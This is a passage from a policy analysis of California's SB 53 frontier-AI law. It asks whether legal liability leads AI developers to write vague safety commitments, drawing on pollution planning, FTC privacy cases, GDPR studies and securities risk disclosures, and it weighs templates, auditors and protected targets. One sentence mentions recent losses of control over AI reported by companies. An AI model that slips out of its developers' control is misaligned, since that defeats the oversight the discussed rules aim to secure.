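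Here scrutiny seems to have made companies write down more, whereas the meat plants responded to inspectors by putting less in their plans. The responses differ because a factory gets into trouble for leaving pollution out of a report, while a company that must keep its promises gets into trouble for including one it later breaks. SB 53 creates both pressures, since developers must report on their risk assessments and follow their frameworks. The law may therefore lead developers to report more fully on what they have done and to make more cautious promises about what they will do.

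Bui's two versions also show how much such estimates depend on the method. In the earlier one, she credited the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 with cutting releases by 65% to 76%. Her measure of the act applied to every plant in the country from 1990 onwards, so she could not easily separate the act's effect from that of anything else that changed at that time. In the later version, she and Kapon measured federal support by the grants each state received. An extra $100,000 in grants was associated with a reduction of only 1% to 1.5% in releases from the state's average plant.

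### What reduced the pollution

Massachusetts introduced reporting before planning, so their effects can be roughly separated. In the data that Bennear presented to EPA, reported on-site releases fell from 17.6 million pounds in 1991 to 11.9 million in 1993 and 5.1 million in 1999. Nearly half of the decline happened by the end of 1993, before the first plan summaries were due. The share is almost the same if facilities that stopped reporting are assumed to have kept releasing their last reported amounts. The plans therefore cannot explain all of the decline, although some companies may have started planning early because they knew the deadline was coming.

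This does not mean that the reports caused the early decline. A few other studies tried to isolate the effect of disclosure, with mixed results:

- In another paper in the EPA proceedings, Kraft, Abel and Stephan compared 40 states. In those with stronger right-to-know policies, a larger share of plants cut their releases between 1991 and 1997. They found no significant link with the states' pollution prevention policies. Their measure counted plants, so a small cut mattered as much as a large one.
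- Stavins and Miller found no sign that chlorine manufacturers chose cleaner technology because they had to report to the federal inventory.
- In slides that EPA published, Bennear looked for a difference between trends in newly reportable chemicals and trends in those that the same plants already had to report. The evidence was limited and usually not statistically significant, though releases improved slightly in a couple of industries.

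The case for fees is even weaker. Fees may fund useful services, but in the Brandeis data they appear to have affected reporting more than pollution itself.

The evidence is most consistent for technical help. Massey cites a 2006 study in which the Massachusetts Office of Technical Assistance found that companies reduced their use of toxic chemicals by an average of 9% more after its advisers visited than before. The office was judging its own work, and companies that invite an adviser may already be planning to change. Still, Bui and Kapon reached a similar conclusion using data on thousands of plants in many states.

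Bennear's comparison supports the combination of plans and public progress reports. The survey makes it plausible that the planning mattered, since most facilities found new options the first time they planned. But the evidence does not establish that a plan would have done much without the reports, the advisers and the air pollution rules that applied at the same time.

SB 53 copies the plans and public reports but offers developers no technical help. They may need less of it because they know more about their models than any state agency does, but they could still learn from one another. Bui and Kapon found that plants cut their releases more when a larger share of their industry, in other states, had access to programmes that gave out information. The knowledge seemed to spread mainly within industries and much less between neighbouring states. Published AI frameworks could also spread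 good practice, but only if they describe it precisely enough for another company to copy. A developer that makes its framework vaguer to avoid a penalty would also deprive its competitors of that information.

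## Privacy policies and investor disclosures: firms held to their own words

Massachusetts never punished a factory for ignoring its plan, but in two other areas of American law, a firm can face legal action when its conduct contradicts what it wrote, as an AI developer can under SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, treats a broken privacy promise as deception. Investors can sue a listed company whose public statements misled them. Researchers have measured the wording of thousands of privacy policies and company reports, providing direct evidence of what firms write under these rules.

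### How a broken privacy promise becomes deception

The United States has no general federal law specifying what a privacy policy must contain. For years the FTC and the White House favoured "notice and choice", in which a company describes what it does with personal data and customers decide whether to accept it. Customers rarely read the descriptions, as Reidenberg, Russell and colleagues (2014) point out in *Privacy Harms and the Effectiveness of the Notice and Choice Framework*.

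The FTC enforces these descriptions under a statute that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them, but it doesn't have to prove intent. In 2014, for example, Snapchat settled a complaint that it had told users their messages would disappear, although recipients could easily save them.

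Vague wording only partly protects a company. Twitter had told users in general terms that it protected their information from unauthorised access. The FTC alleged that Twitter had not taken basic precautions, such as requiring staff to use hard-to-guess passwords, and the company settled in 2010. California's lawsuit against OpenAI similarly relies on general assurances about safe testing.

The FTC has also restricted how companies change their promises. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' details without their consent, but later rewrote its policy and applied the new version to details it already held. SB 53 has no comparable rule, so a developer can loosen its framework for a model it has already trained.

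The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. California can seek a penalty from an AI developer for its first breach, but the maximum is far smaller.

The people who interpret a privacy policy are usually managers deciding whether a new use of data is consistent with it. The legal scholar Christopher Bradley, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *What to do about privacy policies*, argues that a policy constrains a company only if it is clear enough to constrain it even under a "company-friendly reading". OpenAI gave its own safety clause such a reading in February 2026.

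Companies also make precise claims that are false. Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, examined 249 policies and found that 27% claimed to comply with a specific outside guideline. Those policies were generally inconsistent with the guideline's requirements, as anyone could have found by comparing the two documents. The threat of a deception case evidently did not lead these companies to write vaguer policies, perhaps because they thought a case was unlikely.

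It is hard to tell whether FTC enforcement made privacy policies vaguer overall. The agency brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, when few websites had a policy, so researchers have little earlier wording to compare. They have instead compared companies under different rules, or the same companies before and after a new law.

### Whether a model form makes policies clearer

*Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) sorts vague terms into four groups: conditions ("as necessary"), generalisations ("typically"), words of possibility ("may") and loose quantities ("some"). Words of possibility made up 71% of the vague terms in 15 policies from shops, telecoms companies and job sites.

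The researchers then showed people many pairs of statements, asked which statement in each pair was vaguer, and used the answers to give each combination of terms a weight. "May" has a weight of about 2.9, and "may" with a generalisation such as "generally" has a weight of about 4.0. A policy's score is the total weight divided by the number of statements about what the company does with a type of data. Plain statements add nothing to the total. If a policy makes ten statements, five plain, four with "may" and one with "may generally", its score is (4 × 2.9 + 4.0) ÷ 10, or about 1.6.

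The table shows averages recalculated from the scores of individual companies. For the first group, the paper gives an overall average of 1.36, but the ten scores it lists average 1.47.

| Rules on the policy's content | Companies | Average vagueness | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No specific rules | 10 | 1.47 | 1.02 to 2.09 |
| A list of practices to describe, with no set wording (the US-EU Safe Harbor agreement) | 5 | 1.20 | 0.79 to 2.07 |
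| A model form with wording that federal regulators approved (banks) | 5 | 0.53 | 0.35 to 0.96 |

The Safe Harbor agreement let American companies receive personal data from Europe if their privacy policies covered certain practices. Joining may have made little difference to how clear a company's policy was. Four of the five members in the sample were job sites, and all four had clearer policies than the one job site that had not joined. But the fifth member, the bookseller Barnes & Noble, had the vaguest policy of any shop.

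The gap for banks is much larger. Eight federal agencies approved the model form after testing its language on consumers. Banks did not have to use it, but using it guaranteed that their notice complied with the law. The form leaves little room for vague words like "may" because its central table lists reasons for sharing data, and for each one the bank answers yes or no to whether it shares data and whether customers can limit that sharing.

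However, the form did not make banks clear about everything. Two of the five did not say how long they kept data, and two others scored 2.87 on that subject, worse than any company in the other groups. A clear notice can also offer little protection, since a bank can say that it shares customers' data and that customers cannot stop it.

With only 20 companies, the study cannot separate the effect of the form from other differences between banks and shops. It also measures how clear a sentence seems to readers, not how easily a regulator could enforce it. People found "may" less vague when it came with a condition, because the condition gave them some idea of when the company would act. An AI framework full of conditions such as "as appropriate" could therefore score fairly well and still be almost impossible to enforce.

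### What changed after Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to tell people why they collect data, who receives it and how long they keep it, among other things. So it mainly sets minimum content for privacy policies. Its penalties are much larger than SB 53's, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

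*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2020) compared 6,278 English-language privacy policies before and after the law. Software labelled each passage by topic and by whether it gave specific details. For example, "we collect your health data" names a type of data, but "we collect your personal information" does not. For most of the eight measures of specificity, a policy's score was the share of relevant passages that gave such details.

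| | Policies of websites popular in the EU | Policies of websites from around the world |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in number of words | +35% | +25% |
| Became more specific | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Became less specific | 22.7% | 17.8% |

Specificity improved only slightly, and almost as many policies got worse as got better. Linden and colleagues think some companies became less specific because they tried to cover more practices. The Human Rights Campaign, an American advocacy group, added a passage on sharing personal information during legal proceedings or a reorganisation, but did not specify what information it might share.

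Additions like this can lower a score even if the company withdraws nothing. Suppose six of a policy's ten passages on sharing data are specific, giving it a score of 0.6. If the company adds four general passages on practices it had never mentioned, the score falls to 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43, even though readers know at least as much as before. The same could happen to an AI developer that writes about all ten of SB 53's topics for the first time.

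Linden and colleagues checked privacy policies for seven items from a British regulator's guide to the GDPR. On average, 15.1% of the EU group's policies gained an item and 10.3% lost one. Policies most often lost the explanation of how the company would notify users of changes to its privacy practices, which 11.7% dropped. OnlyFans, for instance, had promised to notify users of material changes, but its later policy contained no similar statement. The New York Times added a promise of at least 30 days' notice. Companies may respond to the same law in opposite ways, even on a promise that is easy to check.

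The worldwide group does not show what would have happened without the GDPR, because the law also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The software also makes mistakes, and the researchers could not check its specificity scores by hand.

A longer study, *VASH* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found even less change across 75,145 versions of policies from 2016 to 2025. It scored each policy from 0 to 100 by how general its terms were, using a map of 8,229 terms that runs from general ones such as "information" to particular ones such as "email address". A general term scored lower if the policy explained it with examples. The average policy grew from 60 sentences to 67, but its vagueness score barely moved, from 82.13 to 81.99. Companies were most likely to add explanations in their 2019 updates, and less likely in later years.

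This measure is also a poor guide to enforceability. One company's promise not to sell or rent users' data to outsiders for marketing was rated highly vague because it used general terms such as "personal data" and "marketing purposes", yet a regulator could prove a breach with a single sales contract. The stable average is good evidence that companies kept using general nouns, but weaker evidence about how firmly they committed themselves.

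### Vague optimism and protected forecasts

Securities law treats vague statements more leniently. American courts call empty optimism "puffery" and usually dismiss claims based on it, reasoning that no sensible investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer that had told them it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules, while regulators were finding serious failures. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the statements were too generic to rely on. An AI developer accused of violating SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements could try the same defence for a sentence such as "we take safety seriously".

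Forecasts get a different kind of protection under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed in 1995 because it was concerned that fear of lawsuits was keeping managers from talking about the future. The act's safe harbour protects a firm from liability for a forecast that comes with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. Suppose a company predicts that sales will rise by 20% and warns that it depends on one supplier. If the supplier fails and sales fall, investors generally cannot win damages over the forecast, so the company could safely give a number instead of a vague expression of confidence.

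According to Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick*, courts have required these warnings to be more than a cursory list, to be clear enough for an average investor, and to change as the risks change. But the company does not have to predict the particular risk that eventually causes the trouble. The safe harbour does not excuse false statements about the present. Ervine (2026) notes on a blog for corporate lawyers that companies still face lawsuits for describing a risk as hypothetical, typically alleging that the company warned that something "could" happen when it already had.

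Companies' risk warnings were optional until 2005, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, began requiring most listed companies to describe their most significant risks in every annual report. Researchers could therefore compare what companies wrote voluntarily with what they wrote once the law required it.

### Risk warnings before and after the duty

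Nelson and Pritchard followed 181 companies at high risk of being sued for securities fraud and 112 at low risk, from 1996 to 2010. They measured how long the warnings were, how hard they were to read, and how much text companies reused from the previous year. They measured reuse by dividing the number of distinct three-word sequences that two documents shared by the number that appeared in either. Identical texts score 1, while "We test every new model" and "We test every major model" score 0.2 because they share one sequence out of five.

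The median warning at a high-risk company grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. At low-risk companies, the median never exceeded 600 words while warnings were optional, then grew sharply when they became compulsory. High-risk companies also revised their text more. Their typical reuse score was about 0.61, compared with 0.77 for low-risk companies. After warnings became compulsory, low-risk companies wrote more readable ones, and the two groups became more alike.

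The companies with the most to fear from lawsuits wrote longer disclosures and updated them more often, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis about AI frameworks would predict. They did so because a warning does not commit a company to anything. A company that leaves out a warning can lose its protection, while an unnecessary warning does little harm. Companies in the study added text when their risk of a lawsuit rose but did not remove it when the risk fell.

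The 2005 disclosure duty seems to have helped most where companies had little reason of their own to write warnings. This supports the earlier suggestion that SB 53 could produce a first framework from developers that had published nothing. However, longer warnings were not always more useful. While disclosure was voluntary, longer warnings at high-risk companies were associated with riskier shares the following year. Once everyone had to disclose, length was less useful for predicting how strongly a share would move with the market.

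Companies that had not disclosed risks before 2005 also made more forward-looking statements afterwards, according to a summary of research by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). The researchers attribute this to managers seeing less danger of being sued. If they are right, a legal duty led companies to say more even outside the compulsory section, because it came with protection against lawsuits.

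### Why boilerplate survives

Congress and the SEC warned companies against boilerplate, standard text that could apply to almost any firm, but judges have not consistently penalised it. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, read more than 500 judicial opinions on whether to dismiss suits over forward-looking statements. Judges were less likely to find longer and less specific warnings inadequate.

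The opinions suggest that broad language helps companies because it leaves out fewer risks. Omitting an important risk was the most common reason judges found a warning inadequate. Some judges also seem to have judged warnings partly by their length. One ruled for Motorola partly because its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted a company's warning because it was "virtually identical" to language that a higher court had approved. SEC staff, who review many companies in the same industry, were less likely to write to a company about its risk factors if the wording resembled its competitors'.

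These are correlations among companies that judges or regulators had reason to examine, so they do not prove that copying a rival's text would protect a company, but they give lawyers a reason to recommend copying. Boilerplate also saves work. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) concludes that companies selling shares use it instead of producing information, which lets them obscure sensitive facts or cut short their own investigations.

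The SEC has tried to make long disclosures easier to use. A company with more than 15 pages of risk factors must now add a two-page summary. The American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* describes an experiment with 100 small investors in which such a summary did not change their judgements. SEC chair Paul Atkins has suggested moving risks common to all industries into a shared public list, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*. Companies would then write about the risks specific to them.

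### What specific warnings are worth

Investors seem to respond to specific warnings. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) studied annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011. They measured specificity by using software to count names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and dividing the total by the number of words. On this measure, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" is more specific than "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier". They compared the scores with accounting students' ratings of 94 disclosures and found a moderate correlation of 0.51.

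Share prices moved more in the three days around the release of a report with specific risk factors, after the researchers controlled for many features of the company and the report. To test whether lasting differences between companies explained this link, they matched the 2006 scores to the same companies' reports from 2001 to 2004, before the duty existed, and the link disappeared.

Specific warnings also seemed to help professional analysts. Besides their main valuation of each share, Morgan Stanley's analysts publish an optimistic and a pessimistic one. A wide gap between these two should mean that the price is likely to end up far from the main valuation. Hope and colleagues compared companies whose disclosures were in the most and least specific fifths, and found that this was true only for the most specific fifth.

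Companies with more to hide from competitors, as measured by research and development spending relative to assets, were less specific. The stronger market reaction appeared only among companies with low research spending.

### How much of this applies to AI developers

| Pressure on the writer | Effect in these studies | Does SB 53 create it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for leaving out a risk | Longer text, often in broad terms | Partly, since a framework must cover ten topics |
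| A list of topics without set wording | Wider coverage, with mixed effects on specificity | Yes |
| An approved form with fixed questions | Clearer statements on the subjects it covers | No |
| Protection for forecasts that come with good warnings | More, and more current, warnings from firms that fear lawsuits | No, although good faith can excuse a misleading statement |
| Competitors who could use the details | Fewer names and numbers | No, but developers face it anyway |

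The GDPR results probably apply best here, because SB 53 also lists topics and leaves the wording to the company. They suggest that developers will write longer frameworks that cover more subjects, and that some promises will become more exact and others less so. But averages over thousands of websites are of limited use for predicting how roughly a dozen developers will behave. If one leading developer drops its promise to hold back a dangerous model, improvements in the other frameworks may not make up for it.

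The findings on investor warnings apply to only part of a safety framework. A developer's description of how a model might help terrorists is something like a risk factor, so legal caution should lead the developer to write more. The same caution should lead it to commit to less when it promises to withhold the model. Developers may therefore publish long descriptions of risks and procedures alongside a few binding promises. OpenAI's compliance document, which describes in the present tense what the company does, already fits this pattern somewhat.

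Banks could fill in a form clearly because they knew whom they shared data with. AI developers likewise know who approves a release, which outside group tested a model and when they will publish the results, so they could answer those questions clearly on a form. A form would not help much with how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows, and requiring a number could give readers false confidence.

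AI developers also spend heavily on research, so they resemble the companies for which Hope and colleagues found the least specific warnings and no stronger market reaction. The need to protect trade secrets could therefore explain some of the vagueness that critics blame on the law. Investors can check a sales forecast against the result within a year, but they may never learn whether a developer set its threshold for biological weapons in the right place. This weakens the commercial reward for being specific about the largest risks.

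Copying is a greater danger and also easier to prevent. If a court or regulator accepts one developer's framework, the others could adopt its wording within weeks, making it standard before anyone knows whether it works. But there are so few frameworks that a state official could read them all and would not need to judge them by their length or similarity to one another.

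## Rules that could make specific commitments the safer choice

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks an exact promise risks a small fine and greater reputational harm, which it can almost entirely avoid by keeping its promises vague. Legislators could change that by making vague promises risky too, by excusing honest failures to keep exact ones, or by adding duties that apply regardless of what the developer wrote.

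California may soon try some of these rules. On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would expand SB 53. The bill would require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them, and the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to large developers, according to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta is a co-sponsor and the Assembly's speaker a co-author. The legislature has not yet voted on the bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has expressed support for new AI measures, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026), but that does not commit him to signing this one.

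### A template that asks for exact answers

A California State Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, and that they must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could cite this to defend a very thin framework, since "whether" allows it to answer that it does neither. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) similarly objects that a large company could in effect write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

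A template would replace some of SB 53's open-ended topics with specific questions. A developer would have to state whether an outside group tests every new model, the minimum number of days for testing, and who can waive the test, rather than describe its approach to outside testing. It could still answer "no", but readers would see that answer next to its rivals' answers. The drafter would mainly decide how much to promise, with less control over how firmly to word it.

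*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk "for years to come". It supports letting companies design their own risk management while public bodies verify the companies' claims. Officials can only verify a claim that is specific enough to check against the company's records, so this approach seems to need more detail than SB 53 requires.

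The best evidence for templates comes from privacy policies. In a small sample, banks that used a model privacy form wrote much clearer policies than other companies. By contrast, the EU's data protection law, which only listed topics to cover, barely changed how specific policies were on average. A template would also take little work to produce. New York's new AI office could probably write one under its existing rulemaking power, but California would probably need another law to make one compulsory. Companies might still fill in a template with undemanding numbers or copy one another's answers. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's reports could become a formality, and notes that developers must file quarterly summaries of internal risk even when nothing has changed.

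A template also has to cover the right topics. SB 53 lets each framework define when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new public report (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). The dispute over Google's Deep Think concerned a similar question, whether an updated model needed new tests. A shared definition of substantial modification would probably prevent more disputes than another template question about committees.

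### Official review of the plan

If a regulator can send back an inadequate framework, a company gains much less by writing "appropriate safeguards", because it may have to explain what "appropriate" means before anything goes wrong. Braithwaite's original proposal relied on this kind of review.

The closest existing arrangement is in the EU, where signatories to the Code of Practice send their unredacted frameworks to the AI Office. The Office does not have to approve a framework before a company uses it. But the AI Act allows the European Commission, which includes the Office, to demand information, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, make the provider restrict or withdraw it. Providers therefore have to be ready to defend vague passages. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they are making frameworks more specific.

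The older regimes suggest that reviewers need both expertise, which many food inspectors lacked, and an agreed standard, which the certified planners in Massachusetts lacked. California would be starting with almost nothing. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that SB 53 creates no dedicated regulator and spreads a regulator's functions across several bodies. AB 1 provides for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which might house the necessary expertise. But few people have that expertise, and they often move between government and AI developers. One person who worked on the Carnegie report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. A reviewer might have helped write the framework under review, or hope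 to work for the developer that wrote it.

Review can also cause delay. If every revision needed approval, a company that discovered a new danger might have to wait weeks before adding a safeguard to its framework. The law could avoid this by letting stronger commitments take effect immediately. After an accident, a company could also argue that the state had accepted its plan. To prevent that, the law could let officials object to a framework but specify that their silence does not count as approval.

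### Auditors who judge the plan as well as the conduct

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The promise comes from an accord they reached with the White House in September, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

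Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that control standards and board reviews are due in January. Companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due. Until then, the auditors may have little to check a company against except its own documents. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

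An audit of compliance alone could make vagueness more attractive, because it would mostly catch companies that made promises exact enough to check. In the earlier example of outside testing, the developer would break an exact promise of four weeks' testing in 20% of years and a vague promise in 5%. Suppose an auditor raises the chance that the state proves a breach from 25% to 90% for the exact promise, and from 4% to 10% for the vague one. The table counts only a $1 million fine. Its last row also assumes a 50% chance each year that the auditor calls the vague promise inadequate and the state wins a fine for that.

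| What the auditor does | Expected yearly fine, exact promise | Expected yearly fine, vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| There is no auditor | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Checks whether the company kept its promises | $180,000 | $5,000 |
| Also reports promises that are too vague to check | $180,000 | $505,000 |

The invented figures show only the direction of the effect, and fines of this size matter little to the largest developers. A public finding that a framework is too vague to audit might matter more, because customers and investors could read it. The state would also need a law that makes vagueness a violation. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" may be enough, but California's wording may not be.

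It also matters who chooses the auditor. Under Illinois's law and the White House accord, the company does. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An auditor's judgement that a model is safe enough is harder to recheck than a chimney reading.

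Like the Gujarat approach, AB 1 would have the state choose the evaluators. Evaluators inside a company could see tests and internal arguments that an annual visitor might miss. But each one would be another person with access to sensitive systems, and after a year or two some might start to see problems the way the company does. Bank regulators have had the same worry about examiners stationed inside banks. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

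### Limits on weakening a promise

ARI objects that SB 53 lets a company discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". A stricter law could require notice before a weaker commitment takes effect, so that critics have time to object. With a 60-day notice period, a developer that announced a higher capability threshold on March 1 could not use it to justify releasing a model until April 30. The law could also apply the old text to any model already in training, following the Federal Trade Commission's approach in the Gateway Learning case.

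A less intrusive rule would require each company to list the commitments it has weakened. Zhu found that developers' own accounts often leave out weakenings. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, but the justification doesn't have to identify every commitment they have weakened.

Limits on amendments could lead developers to write vaguer commitments from the start. A developer may be willing to state a numerical threshold if it can easily raise it later, but may write "substantial" instead if it expects to be stuck with the number. A permanent ban on weakening commitments would therefore probably produce vaguer frameworks. A short notice period is less likely to, because it mainly stops last-minute changes and still lets the company correct a bad number.

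Someone also has to decide which changes weaken a commitment. In July, for instance, Anthropic changed who may read its full risk reports, which made the promise both weaker and more exact. A rule that treated every change of this kind as a weakening would be simple, but it would slow some improvements.

### Lighter treatment for a missed target

A company that is free to promise less will usually promise only what it is sure it can do. A law could encourage more ambitious commitments by letting companies label some of them as targets. A company that missed a target in good faith would face no penalty if it reported the failure quickly and explained it in public. Securities law gives similar protection to forecasts that come with proper warnings. Food safety plans also allowed for failure, so a plant that found metal in its sausage was still following its plan if it took the corrective action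 the plan set out.

The table rewrites a vague promise about outside testing, first to fit a template and then to fit a law that protects targets.

| Version | Text | If the laboratory tests for three weeks | If it tests for three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "We engage outside experts where we judge that they would add value." | No breach | No breach |
| Under a template | "Does an outside laboratory test every new model before release? Yes. For at least how long? Five days." | No breach | Breach |
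| With a protected target | "An outside laboratory will test every new model for at least five days before release. Our target is four weeks. If we miss it, we will tell the Attorney General and publish the reason within ten days." | Missed target, with no penalty if the company reports it on time | Breach |

The company answers the template with an exact number, but one it can easily meet. The protected target adds a more useful number, and the public learns each time the company falls short of it. In the audit example, a company with the exact promise faced an expected fine of $180,000 a year. If it reported its slips and the state waived the fine for nine out of ten of them, the expected fine would fall to $18,000.

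Anthropic published its Roadmap without any legal protection, which suggests that companies will write such targets and perhaps that a new rule is unnecessary. A state waiver would also not stop investors from suing over a missed target or journalists from writing about it, and those consequences may worry a large company more than the fine.

Companies could abuse the protection by labelling every promise a target. The law could prevent this by requiring each target to have a binding minimum, like the five days in the table, and by withdrawing protection from a company that keeps missing a target for the same reason.

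The proposed bill AB 1 would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that much of what the public knows about recent losses of control over AI comes from companies' voluntary reports. A missed target is less serious than an incident, but officials depend on the company to report both, and it is more likely to do so if reporting doesn't leave it worse off.

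### Standards that apply whatever the company wrote

A developer gains little by leaving a test out of its framework if the law requires the test anyway. It may even prefer to describe the test exactly, so that it can prove it complied. AB 1, for example, would require risk assessments before internal use and release, even if a company hadn't committed to them in its framework.

The bill would also extend the law to more companies and dangers. It would define a "large" developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, which would cover the well-funded start-ups that SB 53 misses because they have little revenue. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would lower the computing threshold for models from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors, as a catastrophic risk. Developers could then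 no longer claim that their promises about automated AI research fall outside the law.

Another bill, SB 27, would set limits that don't depend on any framework. According to Mowshowitz, it would cap the share of computing power companies use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. These rules are exact, though a company might meet a spending minimum partly by relabelling work it already does. Mowshowitz supports both bills but expects some very good objections to SB 27's main provisions.

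The food safety record supports such minimums, since poultry plants mostly tested for *Salmonella* where a standard existed. The law would also need careful drafting, because the Supreme Beef ruling showed that a regulator can lose the power to enforce a standard if the statute behind it does not clearly cover the danger.

ARI wants a federal agency to be able to set formal standards that draw on the best practices emerging from companies' own commitments. Some developers might hesitate to publish an ambitious numerical target if they expected it to become compulsory. The agency could reduce that worry by phasing in new standards and relying on evidence about which practices work instead of copying the strictest commitment.

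The industry may write some standards itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed the idea and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could probably update its tests faster than a legislature, but it might be lenient with the companies it depended on for money and expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that voluntary commitments are a start but that safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

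### The case for leaving companies free to draft

All of these options assume that somebody knows what a good commitment looks like, but for the most important commitments, often nobody does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that influenced SB 53, points to the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" and warns that early decisions about a technology can shape policy for decades. If a legislature makes today's test for biological risk compulsory, companies may still be running it after researchers have found that it measures the wrong thing.

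A legislator looking for best practice in 2023 could easily have written Anthropic's three-month testing schedule into law. Anthropic later blamed that schedule for rushed tests. If it was right, the law would have forced every developer to keep rushing its tests.

Numbers in a statute also go out of date. Reason Foundation estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms often doubles every 16 months, so developers can build equally capable models with less computing power. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need a quarter as many in 32 months and could fall below SB 53's threshold. AB 1's threshold is ten times lower, which would offset about four and a half years of such progress. ARI, which wants stricter rules than Reason does, agrees that a federal agency would need the power to update such numbers, because Congress can take years to amend a law.

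Governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. Ziosi and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents it as a way to do so "without freezing" the technology. Letting companies draft their own frameworks helps because they try different methods, which regulators can then compare. But regulators learn little from the comparison if every framework says "appropriate testing", so this is a better argument for letting companies choose their methods than for letting them be vague. The Carnegie report says that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

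Some details are dangerous to publish. A framework that listed the exact questions in a test for biological weapons could help a developer train its model to pass, or show an attacker which requests the safeguards are designed to detect. SB 53 allows redactions for such reasons. State-assigned evaluators could read the full text, as the EU's AI Office does, so a commitment could be exact without being public. Outsiders would have to trust the evaluators' judgement, and theft or leaks would become more likely as more people held copies.

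Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to let a company choose and revise its own capability threshold, but not to let it be vague about who approves a release or when it will publish a test result. Legislators could require companies to specify details like these now, and wait to set thresholds until the tests improve. If they want to set thresholds sooner, they could make the thresholds expire after two years unless a regulator reviews the evidence and renews them.
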